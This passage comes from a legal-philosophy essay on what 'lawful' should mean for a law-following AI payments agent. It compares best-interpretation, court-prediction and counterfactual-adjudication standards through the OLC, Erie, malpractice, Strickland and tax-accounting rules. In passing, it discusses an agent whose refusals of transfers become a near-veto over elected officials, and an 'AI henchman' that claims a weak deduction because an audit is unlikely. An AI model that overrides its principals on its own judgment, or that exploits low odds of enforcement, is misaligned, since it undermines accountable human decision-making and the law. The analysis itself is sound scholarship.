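Where the methods disagree, the designer has to choose one or find a way to combine them. Counterfactual adjudication requires much the same choice, because the designer has to say whether the imagined judges are textualists. Predicting real courts doesn't, because the designer doesn't choose real judges' methods. So the disagreement over method is a good reason to prefer predicting real courts to relying on the agent's own reading, but only a weak reason to prefer imagining a court.

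### When the law may have no answer

O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is indeterminate, and cite legal scholar Charles Capps's article on whether the law ever runs out. The distinction matters to an agent because more research can help when the law is hard to discern, but there is no answer to find when it is indeterminate.

Hart thought that the law does not settle every question. He wrote that rules have a core of settled meaning and an "open texture" at the edges, where the words don't decide the matter. One of his examples in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* is a statute that sets a minimum wage for engineers and provides that no later bill on engineers' pay shall become law without the consent of the Engineers' Union. British lawyers agree that one Parliament can't prevent a later one from repealing its laws, but it is much less clear whether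 Parliament can change the *procedure* for repealing them. Hart wrote that such questions have "no answer—only answers" until a court chooses one.

Dworkin denied that judges ever have this kind of free choice. When the rules don't settle a case, he thought, judges still have principles to weigh, and these will favor one side. Shapiro, in a guide to their debate, quotes Hart's later admission that he had made "a serious mistake" in not stressing that principles can count in favor of a result without settling it. But Hart still believed that the law has gaps. Shiner, in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, notes that Hart never denied that judges exercise discretion. Hart claimed only that they have less of it than the scorer in his imaginary game.

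Suppose Hart is right, and the agent finds a real gap in the law. The action isn't unlawful under the best reading, so by definition it isn't unlawful. A defender can say that this is the correct result, because a court that filled the gap would be making new law after the event, and the agent couldn't have broken a rule that didn't exist when it acted.

This is logically consistent but open to abuse. It gives an official who wants the money moved a reason to persuade the agent that the statute is hopelessly unclear, and agency lawyers are good at finding ambiguity in statutes. The designer could require the agent to take every apparent gap to a human, but the agent would then need to tell gaps from hard questions, and legal philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. A predicted ruling is most useful in such cases, as Hart recognized. The spending statute probably doesn't have a gap,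 since one reading of it is clearly better than the other, but an agency will eventually encounter a statute that does.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

For decades, US government lawyers have had to choose between following their own reading of the law and predicting how courts would rule. Most of the important questions go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) reports that people often call OLC a kind of court inside the executive branch. It issues opinions with reasons, and the executive branch has developed norms, similar to judicial ones, about which disputes to take up. McGinnis, in *Models of the Opinion Function of the Attorney General*, called the published opinions the tip of the iceberg and counted at least five filing cabinets of mostly unpublished ones in the office's library.

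The Office of Legal Counsel could advise officials by predicting what the Supreme Court would hold. Prediction has the same attractions for the office as for an AI agent, and would also make it harder for lawyers to present the president's wishes as their own considered opinion.

The alternative is for OLC to give its own best view of what the law requires. Nineteen former OLC lawyers, including Randolph Moss, who once led the office, took this position in their 2004 principles. They also wanted the office to deal candidly with the substantial arguments on every side. The case for this resembles Hart's point about judges. An OLC lawyer whose advice no court will review is nearly in the position of a Supreme Court justice, because nobody will correct her afterwards.

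A constitutional argument also supports this view. Clarke and Epps report that the executive branch claims an "independent constitutional obligation to interpret and apply the Constitution", and that the Supreme Court has acknowledged such an obligation. Officials swear an oath to the Constitution, and guessing what the nine justices think it means seems a poor way to keep that oath. Someone who accepts judicial supremacy would answer that the oath requires officials to follow the courts' view.

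The two approaches usually give the same advice, because any sensible best view relies heavily on Supreme Court precedent. They differ when the Court would defer to the president or refuse to hear the case. To make a useful prediction in those cases, a lawyer has to imagine a Court that reaches the merits and doesn't defer, but she is then doing counterfactual adjudication rather than prediction.

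OLC isn't neutral even when it gives its best view of the law. Trevor Morrison, who studied how the office treats its own past opinions, recognizes that it looks at the law from the executive's standpoint. A critic of his account responded that treating the executive branch as the client tends to obscure each OLC lawyer's own ethical and legal obligations.

Others think the best view shouldn't always prevail. A statute called the War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after sixty days if Congress has not approved them. In 2011, when American forces were taking part in air operations over Libya, Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the operations didn't count as hostilities. Other senior lawyers, including the attorney general, disagreed, but President Obama sided with Bauer and Koh. Goldsmith,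 a former head of OLC, writes that the president's interpretation prevailed although it wasn't the "best" one. Bauer later attacked the idea that OLC's best view should be the default answer in critical national security matters. Some scholars go further and doubt that lawyers have any special ability to identify one best view among several plausible ones. If lawyers lack that ability, an elected president has a better claim than they do to choose.

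The same objection applies to an AI agent that prefers its own best reading to the president's plausible one. Its defenders can say that the agent doesn't overrule anybody, since it only declines to make the transfer itself and a human can still make it. This is a fair answer while humans still do most of the work, but once agents handle nearly all of the government's payments, their refusal is close to a veto.

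It is also unclear how long OLC followed the best-view model in practice. Renan (2017) writes in *The Law Presidents Make* that the court-like office issuing formal, binding opinions had only a "brief heyday", and that a looser process mixing lawyers, policymakers and political leaders has become more prominent. Clarke and Epps cite reporting from April 2025 that the Trump administration had largely sidelined OLC when issuing executive orders. A president who doesn't want the office's best view can choose not to ask for it. A payments agent that reads the statute before every transfer is harder to bypass, although whoever controls the agent can replace it.

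If OLC approved the second $30 million transfer, the best-interpretation standard would have the agent treat the opinion as evidence, much as it would treat a court's ruling. A published opinion that dealt seriously with the words "in a fiscal year" might change the agent's mind, but a one-paragraph memo written the afternoon before the payment, at the request of the official who wanted the money moved, probably shouldn't.

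## Federal courts that predict state courts

Counterfactual adjudication is a new idea for AI agents, but US federal judges have practiced it since the 1940s, the longest test it has had on real disputes. When state law is unsettled, they make an *Erie* prediction of how the state's highest court would rule if it were hearing the case.

### Why a federal court needs state law

Federal courts hear many cases that federal law doesn't govern. If a driver from Ohio injures a pedestrian from Kentucky and more than $75,000 is at stake, the pedestrian can sue in federal court, but the rules on careless driving come from state law. State law can also matter in federal claims. Glassman's *Making State Law in Federal Court* describes employees who sue under federal civil rights law after signing an agreement to arbitrate. Federal law requires the judge to enforce valid arbitration agreements, but state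 contract law determines whether the agreement is valid.

In the late nineteenth century, if no state statute covered the point, a federal judge worked out the answer from the common law, which lawyers treated as a single body of law shared by all the states. (Sachs defends a related view in *Finding Law*.) The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), holding that federal courts must apply the law of the particular state, including the common-law rules that its courts have declared.

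*Erie* left open what a federal judge should do when the state's highest court has not addressed an issue. Walt (2010) points out in *Before the Jurisprudential Turn* that the duty to predict how that court would rule comes from later cases and doesn't follow automatically from *Erie*.

### From *Field* to *Bosch*

At first the Supreme Court wanted federal judges to follow almost any state decision on the point. *Fidelity Union Trust v. Field* (1940) concerned Totten trusts, bank accounts that one person holds in trust for another. New Jersey's legislature had authorized them in 1932, but a vice-chancellor, a single trial judge, twice ruled that the statute hadn't changed the old rule against them. A federal appeals court thought the statute was clear and applied it. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that even a lower state court acts for the state, so federal judges should follow its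 decisions unless they have more convincing evidence of state law. Arthur Corbin, a contracts scholar, complained that a federal court should use "its judicial brains, not a pair of scissors and a paste pot".

The Court retreated in *King v. Order of United Commercial Travelers* (1948). A South Carolina trial court had interpreted an insurance clause in an unpublished decision that no other court in the state had to follow. The Supreme Court said it would be incongruous to make a federal court follow it, since a federal court hearing such a case is in effect another court of the state. It approved of the appeals court's attempt to predict what South Carolina's highest court would probably do.

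*Bernhardt v. Polygraphic* (1956) raised the possibility that even a ruling from a state's highest court does not always settle the matter for federal judges. The Court accepted a Vermont precedent from 1910, but only after noting that no later decisions, doubts expressed by Vermont judges or new legislation had undermined it. If federal judges always had to follow such precedents, Clerkin observes, the Court would have had no reason to check.

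In *Commissioner v. Estate of Bosch* (1967), the Supreme Court told federal judges to give "proper regard" to the rulings of a state's lower courts without treating them as binding. Clerkin infers that a federal judge must be sitting as the state's highest court, because a state trial judge would have to follow the state's appeals courts and the federal judge does not.

The Supreme Court took twenty-seven years to settle, more or less, which court's ruling a federal judge should predict. Its answer, the state's highest court, is awkward because that court can overrule its own decisions.

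### When the imagined court would overrule itself

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, accepts this consequence. In *MindGames v. West Publishing* (2000), it said that federal courts ordinarily treat a state high court's standing precedent as conclusive, but that this is only a presumption. The rule is to predict how the state's highest court would decide the case "and decide it the same way", and occasionally the best prediction is that the state court would abandon its precedent.

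Other circuits state more cautious rules. The Sixth Circuit has said that it anticipates a state court's ruling only when state law is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit has said that federal courts look to existing state law "without predicting potential changes in that law". Suppose a state's highest court ruled for employers in 1950, but everything it has written since suggests that it would now rule for employees. The Seventh Circuit would rule for the employee, while the other two would rule for the employer if they followed their stated rules. In practice the circuits differ less, because according to Clerkin every circuit that regularly handles state law has predicted such a change at least once.

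Bradford Clark, a law professor whose argument Glassman discusses at length, argues that a rule becomes state law only when a state court or legislature adopts it. In his view, a federal judge who applies a predicted rule before then is making law for the state without authority, even if the state court later agrees. In 1957, for example, the First Circuit predicted that Mississippi would drop its rule that an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract. Mississippi's highest court dropped the rule in 1966. On Clark's view, the old rule was still Mississippi law in 1957.

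Counterfactual adjudication gives a different answer, but only if the designer is careful about dates. The new rule counts as the law of 1957 if Mississippi's judges would have dropped the old one that year had somebody asked them, but not if they would have changed their minds only later. The 1966 decision doesn't show which they would have done.

Federal courts have a convention about which date's state law to apply, but it doesn't help an agent much. In *Vandenbark v. Owens-Illinois Glass* (1941), a worker sued over an occupational disease, and the trial court dismissed the suit because Ohio law allowed no such claim. While the appeal was pending, Ohio's highest court overruled its precedents and allowed such claims. The US Supreme Court held that the appeals court had to apply Ohio law as it stood on the date of its own judgment. An agent deciding whether to make a payment issues no judgment,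 so the obvious choice is to imagine a court ruling at the moment the agent acts. The agent can then ignore judges appointed and laws amended after that moment.

That still leaves overrulings the court would make today, which can permit conduct as well as forbid it. Suppose an old Supreme Court decision says that the limit in the spending case covers the year's total, and the agent predicts that today's justices would overrule it. If the test counts predicted overrulings, the second $30 million is lawful, and the agent sends it despite a precedent that every human lawyer in the agency would call binding.

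A designer could let predicted overrulings add prohibitions but never remove them. Some circuits follow a similar one-way rule: when two readings of state law are equally plausible, they choose the one that restricts liability. Glassman objects that this isn't neutral, because it leaves injured people to bear their own losses, which the state may not want. A one-way rule for agents could also harm people, because the agents would refuse some transfers that a court would allow, and those waiting for the money would go without it.

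### Clerkin's ninety-seven predictions

Predicted overrulings are useful for testing the method because the forecast differs from the result a judge would reach by following precedent. Clerkin, then a law student at Columbia, tried to find all of them since *Erie*. He searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "Supreme Court would overrule", followed the citations in the cases that turned up, took new search phrases from those cases, and repeated this until he found nothing new. He counted only the first time a given federal court predicted a departure from a given precedent. This left 97 predictions, 43 by circuit courts and 54 by district courts.

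Clerkin then checked what each state's highest court did next. State courts had agreed with 46 of the predictions and rejected 21, while 30 were still undetermined. Federal judges were therefore right about 69% of the time when the state court answered. Clerkin prefers a figure of 47%, which counts the undetermined predictions as failures, because his main worry is that federal and state courts apply different rules until the state court agrees. But 69% seems the fairer measure of how well federal courts predict, though the questions that reached a state's highest court may not be typical.

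Some arguments did better than others. The table shows six of them, with undetermined predictions counted as unverified. Judges often used several at once.

| Argument for predicting a change | Share of the 97 predictions using it | Share of those verified |
|---|---|---|
| The precedent is very old | 24% | 57% |
| The legislature has changed the surrounding statutes | 16% | 56% |
| Later holdings of the same court are at odds with the precedent's spirit | 39% | 55% |
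| Nearly all other states have changed their rule | 40% | 49% |
| The court has hinted at a change in passing remarks | 32% | 48% |
| Lower courts in the state have moved away from it | 33% | 44% |

Combining an old precedent with later conflicting holdings raised the rate to 70%, but adding more arguments generally didn't help. Predictions that relied on the federal judge's view of good policy did a little worse than average, at 45%. These rates are based on few cases. The argument from changed statutes, for instance, appears in only about sixteen, and Clerkin warns that one new ruling could shift a rate noticeably.

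Clerkin avoids calling a prediction "correct" because the state court rules later. Verification took about eight years on average and sometimes more than twenty. In 1973, a federal judge in Ohio predicted that the state would stop letting railroads avoid liability under certain crossing-signal statutes by showing that the victim had also been careless. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and reversed him. Ten years later, Ohio's highest court abandoned that defense altogether, but only after the legislature had passed a statute replacing it. Clerkin's table lists the prediction as verified, even though the Sixth Circuit may well have been right about what the Ohio court would have done in 1973.

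A federal court's prediction can also help bring about the state ruling that confirms it. Little (2019), in *Erie's Unintended Consequence*, argues that federal courts can change the course of state law in this way. In 1992, Mississippi's highest court noted that a federal appeals court had questioned one of the state court's precedents in 1968, and agreed with the criticism.

This evidence doesn't measure how often *Erie* predictions succeed in general, because Clerkin collected the hardest ones. He presumes that judges who predict *no* change are right far more often. But the timing problem affects every counterfactual ruling, because even when a real court eventually answers the question, it does so on a different date and often after the surrounding law has changed.

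### Dorf's and Glassman's objections

Michael Dorf, a law professor, argued in 1995 that federal courts should stop predicting how state courts would rule. He was especially troubled by judges who assemble a majority from the past opinions of individual justices on a state's highest court. In 1976, a federal judge in Iowa predicted that the state's highest court wouldn't apply a certain state statute because most of its current justices had called the statute unconstitutional or unwise. The Eighth Circuit reversed him, but four years later the Iowa court struck the statute down.

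This was an impressive forecast, but Dorf objects that it treats the law as whatever particular people are going to do, when the rule of law is supposed to be impersonal. People who watch judges count votes may conclude that the law is only the judges' preferences. Dorf thinks a federal judge should reason through the state's law herself rather than try to work out what a state judge is thinking. Only two of Clerkin's 97 predictions relied openly on the views of individual justices, so vote-counting is rare, or at least rarely admitted.

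Glassman, a federal prosecutor when he wrote, objects that telling judges to predict how a state court would rule doesn't tell them how to do it. Different circuits recommend treatises, other states' decisions, majority rules and even common sense. In one much-cited case, the Third Circuit carefully ranked the sources of state law, but its three judges still disagreed about what Ohio law was.

Glassman also does not think that careful legal reasoning can supply the correct answer. A contract needs an exchange, and Ohio's appeals courts once disagreed about whether an employer gives anything for a new agreement signed partway through a job if it merely continues to employ the worker and either side can still end the job at any time. Under ordinary contract doctrine it doesn't, since it can fire the worker a minute later. Most of the Ohio appeals courts that had considered the question held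 that it does, and in 2004 the state's highest court agreed with them. Glassman considers that ruling a doctrinal error, but it is still the law in Ohio.

Glassman concludes that a federal judge should use her independent judgment to choose the best rule that the state's materials allow. He criticizes *Northrop v. Litronic* (1994), in which the Seventh Circuit had to choose among three rules for contracts made with conflicting forms. Judge Richard Posner thought one rule was probably the most sensible but adopted another, because more states had chosen it and Illinois tended to follow majorities. Glassman objects that the court predicted a poor decision by Illinois and imposed it on the parties. He prefers *Green v. J.C. Penney* (1986), in which the same circuit found the Illinois appeals courts divided over an insurance question and picked what it called the superior rule.

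*Green* was a poor forecast. The Illinois appeals courts later unanimously rejected the superior rule, and the Seventh Circuit stopped following *Green* in 2004. Glassman doesn't regard this as an embarrassment, because he never thought a federal court's job was to predict correctly.

Independent judgment is easier to accept from a judge than from a payments agent, because the Senate has confirmed the judge, she has to publish her reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. An agent that picked whichever reading of the spending statute it thought wisest would be making policy, and people wanted it to predict courts partly to prevent that. The Ohio example also counts against an agent that relies on its own reading of the law, because careful study of contract doctrine would have given the wrong answer there, while counting the state's appeals court decisions would have given the right one.

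### Equal treatment

Judges who defend prediction usually appeal to fairness between litigants. Suppose two customers have the same complaint against an Ohio company. One lives in Ohio and has to sue in state court, while the other lives in Kentucky and can choose federal court. If the federal judge applied a rule that Ohio's highest court would reject, the two could get different results because of where they live. A good prediction serves both of the aims that the Supreme Court attributed to *Erie* in *Hanna v. Plumer* (1965): discouraging people from shopping for a favorable court and avoiding unequal administration of the law.

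A federal court's wrong prediction of state law can have permanent effects. In *DeWeerth v. Baldinger*, the Second Circuit predicted in 1987 that New York would require the owner of a stolen painting to have searched for it diligently, and the plaintiff lost her Monet as a result. New York's highest court later rejected that requirement, but the Second Circuit refused to reopen the case. Glassman replies that litigants in state court run the same risk, since a lower state court can also guess wrong and the highest court may decline to hear the appeal.

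Even a good prediction can temporarily create inequality between litigants in federal and state court. In 1992, a federal judge in Pennsylvania predicted that the state would abandon its rule against awarding lost profits to new businesses. Nearly thirty years later, when Clerkin wrote, Pennsylvania's highest court still hadn't ruled on the question, so a new business seeking lost profits had reason to prefer federal court.

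The argument from equal treatment also applies to AI agents. Two agencies might have identically worded limits on transfers, but the first agency's transfer takes money from a contractor who can sue, while the second's injures nobody in particular. The limit binds only the first agency under the court-prediction standard, but it binds both under counterfactual adjudication.

The best-interpretation standard would also usually treat the two agencies alike, but not if the courts have misread the statute. The first agency would then have to follow the courts' reading, while the second agency's agent followed a different and perhaps better one. Someone who cares about equal treatment therefore has a reason to make the second agent ask how the court that would have heard the contractor's case would rule.

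### Asking the state court

Most states let a federal court ask the state's highest court a question of state law instead of predicting the answer. This is called *certifying* the question. The federal court keeps the case and applies the answer. Certification is close to carrying out a counterfactual adjudication, because the state court says what the law is without entering a judgment.

Clark wants federal courts to certify unsettled questions to state courts whenever the state allows it. Glassman thinks routine certification is impractical. A study of cases in 1976 found that certification added fifteen months on average. A later study found a delay of six or seven months, but some questions have taken as long as six years. State courts can refuse to answer, and some, including Texas's, accept questions only from federal appeals courts. In *An Erie Silence*, Shaull studied how state high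 courts responded to predictions by federal courts in the Eighth Circuit and concluded that federal judges should keep predicting. He thinks mandatory certification would work against *Erie*'s main purposes.

An AI agent can't certify a question to a state court, because only a court with a live case can do that. The payments agent's question is also about a federal statute, whose meaning state courts have no authority to settle. Federal courts wouldn't answer it either, because they don't give advisory opinions, which is why the justices turned Jefferson away in 1793.

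The agent also lacks the slower correction that comes from later cases. In 2009, the Third Circuit predicted that Pennsylvania would adopt a new set of rules on defective products. It kept applying them until Pennsylvania's highest court explicitly declined to adopt them in 2014. The mistake came to light because people injured by products kept suing in state court. In the spending case nobody can sue, so a mistaken prediction could go uncorrected for as long as the agent operates.

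The agent's designers could set up a substitute, such as the randomly chosen panels of judges that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. This would help if a panel could answer the agent's question before the money moved, without waiting for a lawsuit. Sitting federal judges probably couldn't serve, because they would be giving the kind of advice that Jefferson asked for, but retired judges could.

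## Other legal tests that imagine a court's decision

Like federal judges making *Erie* predictions, juries have to imagine another court's ruling when a client sues the lawyer who lost his case, and companies have to do so every year when they report doubtful tax claims. Judges and regulators have therefore already had to decide what the imagined court knows and how good its judges are. A designer using counterfactual adjudication has to make the same decisions.

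### The trial within a trial

Suppose a lawyer misses the deadline for filing a client's injury suit. To win a malpractice claim, the client must prove both that the lawyer was careless and that the suit would otherwise have succeeded, because a client with a hopeless case lost nothing when the deadline passed. The malpractice court must therefore "assume the role of the earlier adjudicator," as the Maryland judge Adkins put it, and decide the original case as if the lawyer had handled it properly. Lawyers call this a trial within a trial. California's Supreme Court accepted the basic idea in 1859, and Kohls (2026) reports in *Deja vu* that clients who blame a lawyer for losing an injury case generally still have to go through it.

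The malpractice court could ask how the judge who would actually have heard the case would have ruled, or how a reasonable judge would have ruled. In *Phillips v. Clancy* (Meyerson, 1986), a post office mechanic with severe stomach problems had applied for federal disability benefits, and his lawyer failed to request a hearing in time. When the mechanic sued, the lawyer produced a sworn statement from an administrative law judge who knew the file and said he would have denied the mechanic benefits if he had heard the case.

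The trial court treated this very strong evidence of what a particular judge would have done as conclusive. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed, holding that the question was what a *reasonable* judge or jury would have decided. The court reasoned partly that the trial court's approach would turn judges into witnesses about their own hypothetical rulings.

California's Court of Appeal took the same view in *Mattco Forge, Inc. v. Arthur Young & Co* (Klein, 1997). Mattco, which made metal parts, had sued General Electric for racial discrimination and hired the accounting firm Arthur Young to calculate its lost profits. Twenty-six of Mattco's old cost estimates were missing, so an accountant had the owner write new ones, which went into the files among the originals without being marked as new. Federal judge Richard Gadbois concluded that Mattco had fabricated evidence. He ordered it to pay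 $1.4 million and warned that little of its case would be left by the time he finished with it. Mattco and General Electric then dropped their claims, and Mattco sued Arthur Young for ruining its lawsuit.

Arthur Young argued that Gadbois would have thrown the case out anyway because of other misconduct by Mattco. Justice Klein, writing for the court, thought this was the wrong question, and found it highly likely that another federal judge would have ruled differently. She noted that courts use "would" and "should" interchangeably here, but that the jury must decide what *should* have happened before a reasonable judge.

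Other courts have ruled out forecasts of real juries. In *Chocktoot v. Smith* (1977), the Oregon Supreme Court held that a malpractice court shouldn't try to reconstruct how the actual jurors would probably have behaved, whether by questioning them or by hearing experts on their characteristics. According to an American Bar Association article, the original judge may not testify either. So even a perfect statistical model of the original jury wouldn't address the question before the malpractice court.

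The imagined court also has a fuller record than the real one. In the 1859 case, the client had to show facts that would have been "susceptible of proof at the trial" if his lawyers had been diligent. The record therefore includes whatever a diligent lawyer could have proved, even facts that hurt the client. Klein, for example, wanted the jury to hear about Mattco's own misconduct.

A client who had only a good chance of winning the original case recovers nothing. Mattco had told the jury that even a 50/50 case against General Electric was worth at least $10 million, and the jury awarded $13.2 million for the lost suit. Klein reversed because the trial judge had let the jurors value the case without deciding whether Mattco would have won it. She acknowledged critics who think this rule protects bad lawyers whenever the original case was doubtful. Critics also complain that most lawsuits settle,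 so the imagined trial often would never have happened. O'Connor (2008), writing for Ohio's Supreme Court, kept the rule even for a client who settled and later argued that a trial would have gone better. Such a client must prove both that he would have won and that he would have done better than the settlement.

Courts sometimes have to work out how a case would have ended even though they had no power to hear it. Vernon Minton lost a federal patent suit because he had leased out his securities-trading system more than a year before applying for the patent. His lawyers argued too late that the lease was an experiment, which might have saved the patent, so he sued them in a Texas court. Only federal courts can hear patent cases, but Roberts (2013), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Gunn v. Minton*, held that the Texas courts could decide how the patent suit would have ended because the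 question was "merely hypothetical". Minton's patent would remain invalid whatever they decided, and their answer would not bind any federal court. Roberts expected them to follow federal precedents closely, since those precedents would have applied in the patent suit.

The payments agent likewise needs no authority over the transfer limit to ask how a court would rule on it.

### *Strickland* and the conscientious decision-maker

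Criminal defendants in the United States have a constitutional right to competent lawyers. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when a lawyer's mistakes justify overturning a conviction or sentence. The defendant must show that the lawyer performed unreasonably and that the mistakes caused *prejudice*, meaning a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without them.

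A reasonable probability can be lower than 50%. The justices gave no figure and defined it as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". They thought requiring more would be unfair, because a trial with an incompetent lawyer lacks one of the things that make verdicts reliable.

To estimate this probability, a court must imagine the trial or sentencing without the mistakes. The justices told courts to assume a decision-maker who is "reasonably, conscientiously, and impartially applying the standards that govern the decision". Courts must exclude the possibility of whim or nullification (a jury's refusal to convict someone it believes is guilty). They must also ignore an individual judge's unusual harshness or leniency, and any evidence of that judge's usual sentences.

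The Court added that a defendant has no right to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker, even if a lawless decision cannot be reviewed". No higher court can reverse a jury's acquittal, for example, even if the jurors ignored the law out of sympathy. The justices evidently thought that a decision can be lawless even when nobody has the power to correct it, and counterfactual adjudication depends on the same idea.

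A judge's habits may still matter to the lawyer. David Washington's lawyer relied heavily on his client's acceptance of responsibility because he knew that the sentencing judge valued people who owned up to their crimes. The Supreme Court considered this a reasonable strategy. But a court is not allowed to use that knowledge when it decides whether better lawyering would have changed the sentence. A government could apply the same distinction to its own agents. An agent that helps plan the government's litigation could study the judge, while the payments agent would have to ignore what it knows about him when it decides whether a transfer is lawful.

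Washington complained that his lawyer should have presented more evidence of his good character and emotional distress. The Court thought this evidence would have changed little, and might have backfired because the prosecution would probably have responded with his criminal record. So an imagined hearing has to include the other side's reply. An AI agent that added favorable agency reports to the record in the spending case would also have to consider how a challenger would answer them.

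*Strickland* is less helpful when people disagree about the law itself. Its conscientious decision-maker applies "the standards that govern the decision", such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the parties usually argue about what the evidence shows. In the spending case, the parties would instead argue about what the standard means.

### Tax returns and the chance of an audit

Americans work out their own income tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only a small share of their returns. Taxpayers often have to take a position on an unsettled question, such as whether they can deduct an expense. Regulators and professional bodies have developed several thresholds for how strong such a position has to be:

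- **Reasonable basis.** Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a position that is "merely arguable" doesn't qualify. Practitioners translate the threshold into at least 20% confidence in the Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022).
- **Realistic possibility of success.** This means about a one-in-three chance that the position will succeed on its merits. The 2004 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations applied it to people who prepare other people's returns, and accountants still use it in their professional standards.
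- **Substantial authority.** The legal authorities that support the position must be substantial compared with those against it. This is harder to meet than a reasonable basis but doesn't require better-than-even odds.
- **More likely than not.** The position must have a greater than 50% chance of success.

These thresholds mostly determine who pays penalties. If a taxpayer has substantial authority for a deduction and still loses in court, she owes the tax but generally avoids the 20% penalty for understating it. If she discloses the position on her return, a reasonable basis is usually enough to avoid that penalty. In either case, she may avoid the penalty even though she was wrong about the law. A designer should similarly treat whether a transfer is unlawful as a separate question from how confident an agent must be before it refuses to make the transfer. A designer could also adapt the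 disclosure rule, letting the agent act on a weaker legal position if it reports the transfer to someone outside the agency.

Under the Treasury regulation *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*, the chance that the IRS will not audit a return, or will overlook an item if it does, is "not relevant" to whether the taxpayer's treatment of that item has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. For some claims involving tax shelters, the tax code has a similar rule that also excludes the chance of a settlement.

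The substantial authority standard doesn't strictly require a taxpayer to imagine how a court would rule. She weighs statutes, regulations, court decisions and certain IRS documents, but not treatises or her own lawyer's opinion. Both sides of a question can have substantial authority. Where she lives generally doesn't matter, but a binding precedent in her favor from her own federal appeals court is enough by itself. Her reasoning is easier to check because reviewers know which materials she was allowed to use.

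### Accounts that assume a full examination

A company with a doubtful tax position must also decide whether to count the tax saving in its financial statements. Deloitte's *4.2 Recognition* reproduces the American accounting rule, under which a company may count the saving only if its position is more likely than not to survive examination on its technical merits, including any appeals and litigation. The company must presume that the tax authority will examine the position and will have full knowledge of all relevant information.

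The company also has to consider what would happen if the dispute went to the court of last resort. For constitutional questions in the United States, this is the Supreme Court, which declines to hear most of the cases brought to it. Deloitte advises companies to assume the court will hear the case anyway, so accountants regularly estimate the outcome of hearings that will almost certainly never take place.

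The international rule is similar. Companies using the IFRS Foundation's standards must assume that a tax authority will examine the amounts "it has a right to examine" and will know everything relevant. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, notes that the "authority" may include a country's courts. In reasoning published by New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, the committee that wrote the rule pointed out that companies already had to measure their taxes according to enacted law. If companies discounted those taxes for the chance of escaping an audit, the amounts would also depend on how well the government enforces that law.

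Accountants still consider enforcement in some cases. American companies may rely on a practice that technically breaks the law if the tax authority is widely known to accept it. Deloitte's example is deducting the whole cost of a cheap piece of equipment immediately. Once a position has passed the 50% test, the company also estimates what it would accept in a negotiated settlement, as Deloitte's *Uncertainty in Income Taxes* explains. The company then records the largest amount that it has a greater than 50% chance of keeping, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

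Even if a tax position fails the 50% test, the company may record the whole saving once the deadline for the tax authority to challenge it has passed, because nobody can take the money back. This makes sense for accountants, who want to know how much money the company will keep. But a law-following agent needs to know whether an action is lawful, and an unlawful transfer doesn't become lawful just because it is too late for anyone to sue.

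### A weak position and an unlikely audit

Suppose a company owes $400,000 in tax but claims a doubtful deduction that reduces the bill by $100,000. There is a 2% chance that the IRS notices the deduction and fights it to a final ruling. If that happens, the company has a 25% chance of winning.

The chance of a ruling against the company is 2% × 75%, or 1.5%. If it loses, it has to pay the $100,000 plus a 20% penalty, or $120,000. Leaving out interest and legal fees, the expected cost of claiming the deduction is 1.5% × $120,000, or $1,800, against a saving of $100,000. An AI henchman would claim the deduction, and under the court-prediction standard it would be lawful.

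The tax and accounting rules require the company to ignore the 2% and look at the 25%. A 25% chance is enough for a reasonable basis but not for a realistic possibility of success, and most tax lawyers would probably conclude that the company lacks substantial authority. It can generally avoid the $20,000 penalty by disclosing the deduction on its return. But it can't count any of the $100,000 as a saving in its accounts and must record it as a liability. Under counterfactual adjudication, the imagined court has a 75% chance of ruling against the company, so an agent using a more-likely-than-not threshold would refuse to claim the deduction.

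If the chance of an audit fell from 2% to 0.02%, the expected cost would fall to $18. The results that depend on the 25% would not change.

| Test | Forum | Decision-maker | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial within a trial | The court that heard, or should have heard, the lost case | A reasonable judge or jury | What a diligent lawyer could have proved | More likely than not |
| Prejudice under *Strickland* | The court that convicted or sentenced the defendant | Someone reasonable, conscientious and impartial | The whole record, corrected for the lawyer's mistakes | A reasonable probability, which can be below 50% |
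| Substantial authority for a tax position | No particular court | Nobody in particular; the taxpayer weighs the authorities | Listed legal authorities, applied to the facts | Above reasonable basis, but can be below 50% |
| US accounting rule for counting a tax saving | The court of last resort | The tax authority, then that court's judges | All relevant information | Above 50% |

### Applying these rules to the spending case

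A designer could build much of the imagined court from these tests, taking a judge without personal quirks from *Strickland* and a complete record from the accounting rule.

The sources sometimes conflict, though. Suppose a confidential memo shows that the official split the payment to get around the limit, but the memo is protected by a valid legal privilege. It wouldn't count in a trial within a trial, because a diligent lawyer couldn't have put it in evidence, but an examiner with full knowledge would know about it. The designer still has to choose between a record that includes the memo and one that doesn't.

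None of these tests involves imagining that a court has the power to hear a case when it doesn't. If a malpractice client lacked standing to bring his original suit, he would have lost it anyway, so his lawyer owes him no damages for mishandling it. The international accounting presumption covers only amounts that the tax authority has a right to examine. Deloitte's advice about the Supreme Court comes closest, but that court could choose to hear the tax case, whereas no court could hear the spending case.

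The people who apply these tests also have someone to correct them. If the IRS audits a taxpayer and demands a penalty, a judge can decide whether she really had substantial authority. Roberts was willing to let state courts answer hypothetical patent questions partly because new questions of patent law would eventually reach a federal court in a real case. The Court of Appeal heard Mattco's suit against Arthur Young three times and each time found that the trial court had made a mistake. It took a four-month trial and an appeal to find the third mistake, which was about how to imagine the lost case, and nobody would catch the same mistake in the payments agent's reasoning.

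## Which court, and with what power to hear the case

A malpractice court knows which lost case it has to imagine, and a federal judge making an *Erie* prediction knows she has to imagine the state's highest court. But in the spending case, no court can hear a challenge to the transfer, so the payments agent's designer has to pick a court and assume it has the power to hear one.

### Three courts and one spending limit

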